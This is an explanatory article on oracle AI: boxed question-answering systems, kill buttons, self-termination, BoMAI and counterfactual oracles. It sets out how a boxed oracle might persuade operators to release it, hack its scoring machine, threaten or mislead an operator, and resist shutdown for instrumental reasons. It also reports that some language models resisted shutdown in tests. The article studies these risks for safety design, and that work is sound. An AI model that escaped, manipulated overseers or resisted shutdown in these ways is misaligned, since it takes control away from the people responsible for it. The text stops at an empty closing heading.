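# Question-answering AI limited by self-destruction and a kill button

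## What is an oracle AI, and why would anyone build one to destroy itself?

An oracle AI is an AI system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. The box is the set of physical and software barriers that enforce this limit: the system has no network connection, no robot arms and only one output channel. The operator is the person who types the questions, reads the answers and can shut the system down.

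*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that a pocket calculator is already a narrow oracle. The debate concerns a system that could answer almost any question better than the people asking, and whose aims its makers may have got wrong. Some proposals add self-destruction to the system's confinement, so that it terminates automatically after an answer or when a set condition is met. Others give the operator a kill button that can end the run at any moment, or make shutdown the system's goal.

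### Where the idea came from

The name "oracle" comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended the idea in December 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, gave a sample goal: find the most accurate answer you can within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources of information, and print it on ten pages. This seemed to him easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world in line with "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The oracle could then advise on how to build anything more ambitious. He said in the same message that he had no settled opinion on the plan.

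He was answering Michael Wilson, who thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous to have around. Wilson argued that if you ask an oracle for a plan of action, it reshapes the world anyway, with you as the intermediary.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer journal article, makes a more detailed case for the oracle. A machine without manipulators or a factory has far fewer ways to escape, which is useful even if some remain. People would also have to agree on less to build one. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different autonomous AI to reflect their own values, but they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately.

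Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that this description is as short as it looks. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he pointed out that a spinning hard drive tugs very slightly on everything near it, so a machine with no effects except its answers is physically impossible. Somebody has to define which effects count, and the machine has to draw the line where its makers would. He argued that building an oracle therefore involves solving much of the problem of giving an AI the right values, though he did not deny that people could do it. His argument seems strongest for questions about what people ought to do, where a good answer depends on values that the oracle would need to have. The companion paper's argument holds up better for a question about next month's rainfall.

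The longer article, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. It reviews the available methods of control and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. Even a flawless box would not remove the danger, because people outside it read the answers and act on them, and a sufficiently skilled oracle could use them to influence what people do.

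In the companion paper's examples, an oracle could find the argument that persuades a particular operator to release it, hand over a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, even with a kill button. As evidence that an AI could talk its way out of confinement, the paper cites five games in which Yudkowsky played the AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to earn $10 if they kept him in. Three of the five let him out. A few informal games with one persuader are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the idea that any sensible person would refuse.

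A better box would not remove this channel because, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains, people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 article as showing that isolation offers little guarantee when the AI's aims differ from its users'. The article's own abstract is less pessimistic and allows that the oracle may be the safer choice.

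### Why staying switched on pays

The usual explanation of why an oracle would try to manipulate people treats it as a system that maximises reward, a number that scores how well things have gone. Such a system "wants" something only in the sense that it picks the output with the highest expected reward.

A delivery driver earns £1 a parcel and delivers ten parcels an hour over an eight-hour shift. The pay is the reward, and the shift is the episode, meaning the single run over which the reward adds up. For an oracle, the episode runs from the question to the system's termination. At noon, halfway through the shift, the depot tosses a coin for each van to decide whether to call the driver back. The driver has earned £40 by then and has an even chance of earning another £40. The expected value of the day's pay is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability: ½ × £40 + ½ × £80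 = £60.

A driver who leaves his phone off never gets the call and makes £80. He doesn't have to dislike the depot or enjoy working afternoons to do this. Missing the call is worth £20 to him. It is an instrumental goal, which means he seeks it because it helps him achieve his final goal, the pay.

The same calculation applies whatever the system is rewarded for. Let *R* be the reward a system has already secured, *V* the further reward it expects if it keeps running, and *p* the probability that someone shuts it down first. Its expected total is *R* + (1 − *p*)*V*, so the prospect of shutdown reduces that total by *pV*. Whenever *V* is above zero, the system gains by lowering *p*, provided that doing so sacrifices less reward than it adds.

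Steve Omohundro set out a version of this reasoning in 2008, and Bostrom later restated it as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same few intermediate goals, including staying in operation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that exists only to win but still has a reason not to be turned off during the game. An oracle rewarded for correct answers is in the same position, since more time and hardware would help it answer correctly. The forum encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* describes an extreme case, in which an oracle converts all the matter outside its box into computing equipment to answer better.

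Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this a formal counterpart by proving theorems about agents that move between states and collect rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains how shutdown enters into the theorems. A shut-down system stays shut down, so that state leads only to itself, while other states lead to further ones. Suppose that staying on keeps four final states within reach and shutting down leads to a fifth. If we know nothing about which of the five the reward favours, the chance that shutdown is best is one in five. It takes a rather particular reward to favour shutdown. But designers choose rewards deliberately, and one proposal for a self-destroying AI is to write such a reward.

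### Three ways to end the run

Some designs end the oracle on purpose to try to deal with *V*, or with what the system might do for the sake of *V*. They differ in who ends the run and when.

| Design | Who triggers the end | When | Danger it should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination after each answer | An automatic mechanism | Once the answer is out; in the strictest version, before anyone reads it | Answers that serve a plan reaching beyond the present question |
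| Kill button | The operator | At any moment during the run | Harmful behaviour that the designers did not foresee |
| System that seeks its own shutdown | The system itself, or an operator whom it induces to act | At the first opportunity, or after a task that the operator has made the condition | A very capable system using its abilities to take control |

Terminating the oracle after each answer is meant to reduce *V* to zero. The driver's shift now ends after a single parcel, so nothing he says to the customer can earn him anything later. This works only if he cares about today's pay alone. Researchers call a system that cares only about immediate reward myopic. Whether myopia removes the reason to escape depends on a formal model of an oracle that can gain reward by getting out of its box.

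The kill button leaves *V* unchanged. The depot can still phone, and the driver still stands to lose £20 if he hears the call. So the button lets the operator respond to surprises, but it also gives the system a reason to keep the operator from pressing it, perhaps just by seeming harmless. One suggested fix, utility indifference, is like paying the driver for the lost afternoon so that he loses nothing if the depot calls.

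A shutdown-seeking system is rewarded for being off, so the better it is at influencing people, the sooner it should be shut down. A separate problem is that it might not do anything useful first.

### Limiting what it can do, shaping what it wants

Both kinds of safeguard appear in the companion paper. Capability control restricts what a system can do, regardless of its goals. The paper's box is a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) in a concrete bunker. It suggests surrounding the cage with high explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off, which would act as a literal kill button. The paper also lists resetting the oracle after each run as a way to stop certain long-term plans from forming.

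Motivational control shapes a system's goals so that it has no inclination to do harm even where it could. According to the companion paper, most of the benefit from further research will probably come from motivational control, because people already know a good deal about physical confinement. Teaching a system to behave well by reward and punishment is easier than writing out the goal explicitly, but it makes it much harder to confirm that the system has learned the intended goal.

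The kill button is a form of capability control. It depends on an operator noticing the problem in time and on the button still working. Shutdown-seeking relies almost entirely on the system's motivation, so if training has produced some other goal, there may be nothing left to stop the system.

Terminating an oracle after each answer is a form of capability control, but it also relies on the oracle's motivation. A mechanism cuts the power whatever the system wants, which stops it from acting later. Its printed answer, however, continues to have effects. An oracle that cared about next year could write its one answer to influence what happens then. Only a system with myopic goals, meaning that it places no value on anything after its own termination, has no reason to do this. None of the three designs gives the operator a way to tell whether the answer is true.

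### How much the arguments assume

All this assumes a goal-directed system far more capable than its operators. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make this assumption explicitly, treating the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent because a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it doesn't establish how likely the hardest case is.

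Yudkowsky thought that an oracle needs goals. Correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, so anything that produces them reliably must be selecting hard for correctness, choosing what to find out and how to think. Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a model of the world with a system for answering questions about it. They would train it explicitly to have no goals of its own. But they grant that even a system that only answers questions may count as an agent acting indirectly on its surroundings, and they want to guard against the risk that goals emerge unplanned.

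The step from having goals to resisting shutdown also has critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that a system may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences. Staying on could serve one goal and damage another, so the argument needs further premises about what the goals are and how much each one weighs. The driver, for example, might also mind letting the depot down, perhaps by more than £20. The philosopher Gallow goes further, giving no better than even odds that an agent will make choices that promote its own survival, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the convergence argument against him. The paper concedes that showing an incentive's direction but not its strength does not yield a prediction. It seems right to read the sum with *V* in it the same way, as identifying a reason to avoid shutdown that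 other reasons may outweigh.

It is disputed how well any of this describes language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Some of them have resisted shutdown in tests. *Existential Indifference* (2026) offers the interpretation that this behaviour most probably comes from training text full of human self-preservation, and that current models do not work out instrumental goals for themselves. If this is correct, the calculation involving *V* does not explain the test results, although a system that imitates a reluctance to die might still get in its operator's way.

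In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals more directly in a small experiment. They had a language model move through a grid towards a target, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and examined its internal activity. That activity contained a rough map of the model's position and the target's, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. This is some sign of goal-directedness, though the task lasted only a few steps and had nothing to do with shutdown. The researchers also concluded that a model's behaviour is not enough to establish what goal it is pursuing, and that examining its internal activity is also necessary.

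## Does switching the system off after each answer remove its reason to escape?

Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as making a single decision, in which it answers a question by picking one output from a list. Almost every output leads only to the end of the run. At least one, which they call *e*, eventually gets the oracle released, for example by persuading the operator. They assume, pessimistically, that the list always includes such an output and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks *e*.

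Suppose the question is about next month's rainfall and the oracle can choose from three outputs. In this invented example, an accurate forecast earns a reward of 0.9, a poor one earns 0.2, and *e*, which leads to escape, earns 1. The oracle would choose *e*, even though its reward is only slightly higher than the reward for an accurate forecast. Raising the reward for accuracy wouldn't help much, because an escaped oracle could presumably take over the source of its reward and give itself the maximum.

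Suppose a mechanism switches the oracle off as soon as it prints its answer, before anyone reads it. Printing *e* earns nothing, because it can't get the oracle released during the run. The forecast earns nothing either, because nobody has read it and rewarded it. All three outputs earn zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this arrangement safe but "totally useless", since the oracle has no more reason to print a good forecast than a string of random letters. It could print *e* by chance, though that is very unlikely if the list is long.

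An oracle has a reason to be helpful only if its reward depends on how good its answer is, and for most questions somebody has to read the answer to judge that. But this gives the oracle a reason to manipulate the reader, which is the central dilemma of the design. One solution, the counterfactual oracle, is to have a machine score a few answers that nobody reads. Another is to lock the reader in with the system until the run is over.

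### Why the system must care about one run only

Both ways out require a myopic oracle, and switching a machine off does not make it myopic.

Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 0.9 in this run and leads to 0.5 in the next. A slanted answer earns 0.7, but it makes the operator so trusting that the next run earns 1. If the oracle gives the next run a weight of *w*, the honest answer is worth 0.9 + 0.5*w* and the slanted one 0.7 + *w*, so the slanted answer is worth more once *w* is above 0.4. If it would raise the reward in ten later runs by the same amount, the threshold falls to a weight of 0.04 on each, and for a thousand runs it falls to 0.0004. So if an oracle expects people to consult it thousands of times, it has to be almost completely indifferent to later runs for the honest answer to remain the better choice.

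Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on this even for an oracle that can only choose from a list of short answers people have judged safe. With 32 permitted answers, two questions allow 1,024 pairs of answers, and checking each answer separately does not check the pairs. An oracle that valued later reward could spread a dangerous message over several answers, each harmless by itself. Terminating it between questions wouldn't prevent this if a later run could work out how to continue the message.

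### A sealed room with the operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the best worked-out version of a design that locks the reader in with the system. The system, called Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, which make up an episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer completes the episode by entering a reward of zero for every remaining step before the door opens. There is also a time limit. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

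If the operator leaves after the sixth step of a ten-step episode, BoMAI gets at most 6 points, because the last four steps add nothing. Nothing the operator then does outside, whether on BoMAI's advice or under its influence, can change that total. BoMAI chooses its outputs only to maximise its total for the episode, so money or power in the outside world is no use to it. Cohen and colleagues therefore call it "unambitious".

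The room deals with part of the dilemma. BoMAI has a reason to satisfy the operator, because he scores the answer before the run ends, and he can't act outside the room until his actions no longer matter to BoMAI. BoMAI can still influence him inside the room. Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator as a safety measure. He is there because no machine can yet score answers such as a research proposal.

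BoMAI also provably becomes useful in the sense that, in the long run, it earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor, who is not the operator, chooses BoMAI's outputs in some episodes so that BoMAI can learn from the results. BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it does so shrinks towards zero. Michael Cohen explained this arrangement in a forum discussion of the design, Cohen (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He said that a system that explored out of curiosity alone would sooner or later try killing everyone to check whether that raised its reward.

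### What BoMAI has to believe

The argument about the door describes how the room really works, but BoMAI acts on what it has learned. It compares world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from BoMAI's outputs, and plans using the currently most probable one.

Cohen and colleagues noticed that two of these models could fit the evidence equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number in the computer's memory. The two numbers are identical unless someone tampers with the memory, but under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something after he leaves that ends with someone overwriting the memory.

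The remedy is to bias BoMAI against such models from the start. A model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only a limited number of memory cells, *ℓ*, during one. Its initial weight is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory is unlimited. But if a model makes today's reward depend on what the operator does next week, it has to compute next week's events during the episode, which should take extra memory. If it needs ten more cells than another model, then other things being equal, it starts with 1/1,024 of that model's weight when *β* is ½, and one ten-billionth when *β* is 1/10.

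Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that is *not* benign needs more memory during the episode than the true model of the world does. From this they derive the theorem:

As *β* → 0, P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1.

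Designers can bring this probability as close to certainty as they like by penalising memory heavily enough. This is because BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate and, if *β* is small enough, also ends up, with high probability, using no more memory than the true model. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

The proof also requires that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true model is among those BoMAI considers. BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world and a great many alternatives to it to meet the second condition. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and offer it as a guide to designing systems that can be built.

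### How good is the assumption?

Cohen had posted an earlier version of the argument on the forum in 2019, with cash prizes for good objections. That version penalised models for computing time instead of memory. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a model could avoid the penalty by working out its predictions for the first *N* episodes in advance and storing them in a table, which makes the program only slightly longer. He estimated that the penalty would have an effect only when *N* was too large for anyone ever to run that many episodes, and Cohen conceded the point.

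Another worry was that the most probable model might contain simulated intelligent beings who predicted BoMAI's observations accurately for their own purposes and could later mislead it. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate before the limit at about one in five, which he called very high.

By February 2020 he had replaced the time penalty with the memory penalty and described the old assumptions as obsolete, so Christiano's table doesn't refute the Space Requirements Assumption. The table is still a useful warning, because the newer theorem is also about the limit, and the table shows that such a theorem can be correct without applying to any number of episodes that people could actually run.

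The evidence for the newer assumption is thin, as its proposers acknowledge. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) took ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. For each task, they found the narrowest neural network with an above-median score. They used the network's width as a rough measure of memory and the number of variables in the task as a measure of the task's size.

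Tasks with more variables generally used wider networks, with 8 units for a task with three variables and 400 for one with 24. But the number of variables didn't fully determine the width. A task with only two variables used 20 units, and a harder version of the 24-variable task used 1,600.

The assumption is specifically that modeling a room together with the world outside takes more memory than modeling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues found no data on a task nested inside a larger one, and they don't claim to have settled the matter. Their intuition is plausible, since keeping track of more things usually takes more memory. But the theorem requires the assumption to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, and ten leaderboard entries that differ in many other ways provide little evidence about exceptions.

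The theorem also doesn't give a date by which BoMAI becomes safe. One commenter on Cohen's post argued that trial and error could produce a guarantee of the same form. Each time a wrong model led BoMAI to attempt tampering and mispredicted the result, that model would lose credibility, so it could mislead BoMAI only a limited number of times. Even one successful attempt might be too many. Cohen replied that he had designed the proof so that safety did not come from trying dangerous things first.

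For the period before the limit, he and his co-authors have only an informal argument. BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. This would happen well before BoMAI knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The expectation is sensible, but they themselves call it "hand-waving".

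### The moments before the end

A myopic system still has a reason to keep its current run going. In the earlier sum, *R* + (1 − *p*)*V*, the term *V* now covers only the rest of the episode, but it stays above zero until the system receives its last reward. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms to BoMAI and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If he does, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, because it would get zero for every remaining step if he rushed to hospital.

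One partial fix from the discussion is to let the operator give a single reward for the whole episode, which then ends. BoMAI would gain nothing by keeping him in the room, but it would still gain from anything that made him enter a high reward.

How the designers define the end of the episode also matters. If reward keeps accumulating until the power goes off, even a perfectly myopic system has a reason to disable the switch, because doing so makes its episode longer. BoMAI avoids this because its goal covers a fixed number of steps. A design that relied on the switch alone would need the same limit in its goal.

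The system's influence on the operator during those steps is harder to limit. One participant in the forum discussion thought it more than 90% likely that, given long enough exchanges, BoMAI's best strategy would be something like hypnosis, or persuading the operator of a worldview that made him generous with rewards. The operator might then spread those ideas outside the room. Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no reason to choose ideas for the damage they did outside, so any catastrophe would have to be an accident. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Cohen seems right about motive, but the theorem is only about motive, and an accident caused by an extremely persuasive system could still be serious.

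BoMAI might also threaten the operator with harm in the outside world unless he gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would hardly be credible, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. Their argument depends on the operator knowing which of his later actions would carry out the threat, and they grant that he might act as BoMAI's agent without realising it.

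Another commenter distrusted the door, arguing that BoMAI can most easily get a high reward by manipulating the operator and has no need to try anything harder while that works. On this view, sending in someone who is very difficult to manipulate makes an attack on the hardware more attractive. Cohen disagreed about where the safety comes from, but he replied that BoMAI lacks aims in the outside world if and only if the box is secure. So secure engineering is still necessary even if the system is terminated after each answer, because any system has to run for a while to produce an answer, and the walls and the switch have to hold during that time.

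### Resetting and destroying

BoMAI persists from one episode to the next. It keeps a record of every earlier exchange and learns from it, and only its reward count resets to zero. Destroying BoMAI after each answer would also destroy that record. Both theorems depend on the record because they describe what BoMAI has learned in the limit of many episodes, which a system that starts afresh each time never approaches.

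Resetting the system, which means wiping whatever it stored during the run, stops it from carrying a plan forward in memory but also prevents it from learning from its mistakes. Operators could compromise by training the system first and then restoring the same saved copy for every question. BoMAI's theorems would not cover that arrangement, and the system's safety would depend on what goal the training had produced.

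A system that values what happens beyond the current episode may try to avoid being reset. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment on game-playing agents that learned out of curiosity. They avoided dying even though death only sent them back to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar to be interesting. The agents kept what they had learned after a reset, and they valued what came next. A system that values nothing beyond the current episode would not care whether it was reset or destroyed.

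### If somebody looks early

In the simplest design, the operators switch the system off and then read its answer. Conitzer doubts that even this is safe, because the system may have written the answer to trick people into reactivating it outside the box. He suggests it could have a reason to try this, even though it would seem to gain nothing after its run had ended, because it may think there is some chance that people will read its answer before they switch it off.

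Let *q* be the oracle's estimate of the probability that someone reads the answer early, and *s* the probability that a manipulative message then gets the oracle released. If release gives a reward of 1, writing the message has an expected reward of *qs*. Every other output in this design has an expected reward of zero, so the message is the best choice even if *q* is one in a million and *s* is one half. Strict discipline among the operators helps only if the oracle is certain of it, because the calculation uses the oracle's estimate rather than the true probability.

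The objection is much weaker if the oracle is rewarded for honest answers. If accuracy were worth even 0.01 on average, an oracle that had to choose between an accurate forecast and a message worth 0.0000005 would print the forecast. But it might not have to choose, because it could print an accurate forecast and add a paragraph written for an early reader.

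## Why would a system about to be shut down give a useful answer?

To get useful answers from a system about to be shut down, Armstrong and O'Rourke reward it only in runs where nobody reads the answer. Their counterfactual oracle prints its answer first, and a random draw then decides whether people will read it. In nearly every run, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. In a few runs, say one in a hundred, the draw produces an erasure event, and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, a machine stores it, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle according to how closely the answer matched the outcome.

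The oracle must have no way to predict the draw. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, it would have no reason to make that answer good. Since it can't, it has to give its best answer every time in case this is the run that counts. The oracle gains nothing from the other ninety-nine answers, but the people who read them benefit.

### How the reward favours an honest forecast

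The machine needs a formula that gives the oracle no reason to distort its forecast. Let *F* be the quantity being forecast, such as a share price in three months, and *o* the number the oracle prints. A proper scoring rule is a formula *S*(*F*, *o*) whose expected value is highest when *o* equals 𝔼(*F*), the expected value of *F*.

One proper scoring rule is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £4 or £10, so that its expected value is £7. A forecast of 7 misses by 3 either way and scores −9. A forecast of 10 scores 0 half the time and −36 the other half, which averages −18. In general, if *m* is the expected value of *F*, the expected score is

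−Var(*F*) − (*m* − *o*)²,

where Var(*F*), the variance, measures how widely *F* spreads around *m*. If the forecast has no effect on *F*, the oracle can change only the second term, and it does best by setting *o* = *m*. If people read the forecast and react to it, *m* and the variance both depend on *o*, and the argument fails.

The erasure event, *E*, restores the argument. The oracle's reward is

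*R* = *I*_*E* · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_*E* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If erasures happen with probability *ε*, the expected reward for printing *o* is

*ε* · 𝔼[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*] + (1 − *ε*) · 0,

where the vertical bar means "given that". The factor *ε* is the same for every possible answer, so it drops out of the comparison, and the oracle picks the answer with the best expected score in the erasure runs. Nobody reads *o* in those runs, so *o* cannot affect *F*. The scoring rule then makes the best output

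*o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*),

the expected value of *F* given that nobody ever reads the answer. A message that would talk the operator into opening the box still earns nothing in a run that people read, and in an erasure run it is just a bad forecast.

This holds only if the oracle cannot influence the draw that decides whether its answer is erased. Under the squared-error rule, it scores zero when people read its answer and usually less than zero when the answer is erased and the machine scores it, so it would gain by preventing erasures. A rule with positive scores would instead give it a reason to cause them.

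The design does not limit the length of an answer. The operator can ask several questions in one run and let the machine add up the scores, or ask for the most likely outcome and its probability.

### An oracle for 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody read a forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company as input and output a predicted profit. When people read the forecast, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast.

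For the company that would have earned 6, a well-trained oracle forecasts 6. People read the forecast, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast was correct for the case where nobody reads it, but 1.8 lower than what the company earned. A forecast that comes true after people read it, which researchers call self-fulfilling or a fixed point, would have to satisfy *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the runs that people read would do best by forecasting 10.5, which would raise the company's profit 75% above the original 6.

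The network learned only from erasure events, and its mean squared error in those runs fell to zero. The error did not fall to zero in the runs where people read the forecasts. The formula implies that each company's profit ends up 1.3 times the oracle's forecast, so even a perfectly trained oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. This confirms the algebra for a reaction the experimenters chose. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment is not evidence about whether a very capable system would try.

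A real oracle would also learn slowly this way. With one erasure in a hundred runs, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 runs, and more frequent erasures would deprive people of more answers. Rubi and Johannes count the cost and delay among the design's main drawbacks in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*.

The scored runs are a random sample of all runs. Paul Christiano had proposed training on randomly chosen cases because, he argued, if the learner cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the ones where people rely on it. An oracle trained on historical records has no such guarantee. Rubi and Johannes point out that its own forecasts never affected those records, so the training doesn't settle whether it will later account for the effects of its forecast or predict what would happen without the forecast.

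### Two diagrams, each with arrows missing

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used diagrams to reach the same conclusion about the oracle's incentives. In their diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. A system has an incentive to control something if doing so would raise the expected reward. They prove that this can happen only when a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward.

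An ordinary question-answering system's answers affect the world because people read them and act on them. The state of the world in turn affects the system's reward, because events determine whether an answer was correct. The system therefore has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt.

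The counterfactual oracle never has both an incentive to influence the world and a means of doing so through its answer, which takes two diagrams to show. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrows lead into the reward and the system has nothing to gain from influencing the world. When the machine scores the answer, the system would still gain from influencing the world, but no arrow leads from its answer to the world.

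The diagrams make the logic easy to check, but they cover a single decision, so they leave out any interest the system has in later runs. They also assume that the designers have drawn every arrow. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a system might influence its reward in a way the model leaves out. They cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code. If an oracle's answer could exploit the scoring machine in a similar way, the diagram for the erasure runs would need another arrow, directly from the answer to the reward.

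### Can the oracle cheat the scoring machine?

One answer is to make the machine too simple to cheat. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends keeping the oracle's output in isolated storage while someone else records the true outcome. The machine then only has to measure the distance between the two. The author at first thought this made cheating impossible.

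Alexander Turner objected that a physical machine still has to do the measuring, and that making this machine very hard to hack runs into the same problems as building a secure box, because the system inside is still looking for a way around the barrier. The author replied that the risk seemed much smaller than if people produced the score after seeing the answer. That seems right, since a subtraction gives the system far less to manipulate than a human reader does.

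The discussion then raised a problem that a secure machine doesn't solve. One oracle might try to minimise the real distance between its answer and the outcome, while another tries to minimise whatever number the machine reports. They behave identically in training as long as neither gets a chance to tamper, so the designers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

Even the oracle that minimises the real distance between its answer and the outcome could do so by changing the outcome to fit its answer, if it escaped the box. The designers need a system that predicts the outcome as if it had no influence over it, even when it does. The author called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and was unsure whether training could reliably produce one.

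Another participant thought that ordinary training, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error, would not push it towards hacking, but granted that a network that set its own error to zero would receive no further corrections. The participants did not settle the empirical question of how often training would produce such a network.

### Questions that a machine can mark

The operator can ask only questions whose answers the machine can later score without help. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment works. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. They then have to pay for the trial and wait for its result without ever seeing the forecast.

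*Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 announcement of $1,000 in prizes for good questions, shows how to get round the restriction in one case. Suppose a funder has a million AI safety projects to choose from. The funder promises that if an erasure happens, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their work. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform a random rival. The promise gives the question an outcome to score, although people still have to judge which team did better.

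According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong gave the same amount for questions to an oracle that picks from a short list of answers. He thought the best counterfactual suggestions used the oracle to report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

One such entry asked the oracle to predict the highest-rated posts over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If an erasure happened, software would compare the predicted posts with the ones people wrote. The entrant admitted that an oracle might be able to attack this software, since judging whether two essays are similar is much harder than subtracting one number from another.

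A participant called cousin_it proposed a more general method. You promise that if the oracle's answer never appears, you will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. You ask the oracle to predict that message, which could contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers.

cousin_it also found the flaw in this idea, and won $150 for it. Suppose a hostile AI would take over during the week in which nobody hears from the oracle. That AI, rather than you, would then write the message, and an oracle that predicted it accurately would deliver the text to people in a world where the takeover hadn't happened. The oracle would have no bad motive at all. If people also used oracles during that week, the message could draw on predictions from the week after, and a hostile AI decades away might pass text back along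 the chain.

cousin_it first concluded that nobody should use oracles capable of long answers. Another participant found this too categorical. The hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain control of a different one, and it might not choose to.

The discussion then produced a partial remedy. Whenever an oracle that predicts *N* days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for *N* days, and insurance compensates the clients who go without. This breaks the chain but doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises within the *N* days, so long-range forecasts remain riskier than short ones.

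### Asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking the question again after an erasure, though that is the natural response. In the example of the company that would earn 6, suppose people always ask a backup oracle after an erasure. The backup predicts 6, people read the prediction, and the company earns 7.8. The original oracle can anticipate this, so its best answer is now 7.8, and it is again predicting a world that has reacted to a forecast.

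Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would obey the ban. People might rephrase the question or split it into parts, and the answers to related questions could reveal much of what the erasure was supposed to hide.

The ban is even harder to enforce between organisations. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When an erasure hides the forecast by OpenAI's oracle, people can still read the one by DeepMind's, and vice versa. With the company's numbers, if DeepMind's oracle forecasts 6, OpenAI's should forecast 7.8. DeepMind's should then forecast 8.88, and OpenAI's 9.53. The two forecasts are consistent only if both are 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling answer that the design was meant to avoid.

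If both companies used the same random draw, an erasure would hide both forecasts at once, but the competitors would have to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes also consider asking what would happen in a world where nobody can build an oracle. Such a world may differ too much from ours for forecasts about it to be useful, and nobody can train an oracle on it because no run takes place there. As a closer substitute, they suggest asking the oracle to predict what would happen if people read the output of a much simpler forecaster instead.

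### A forecast for the wrong world

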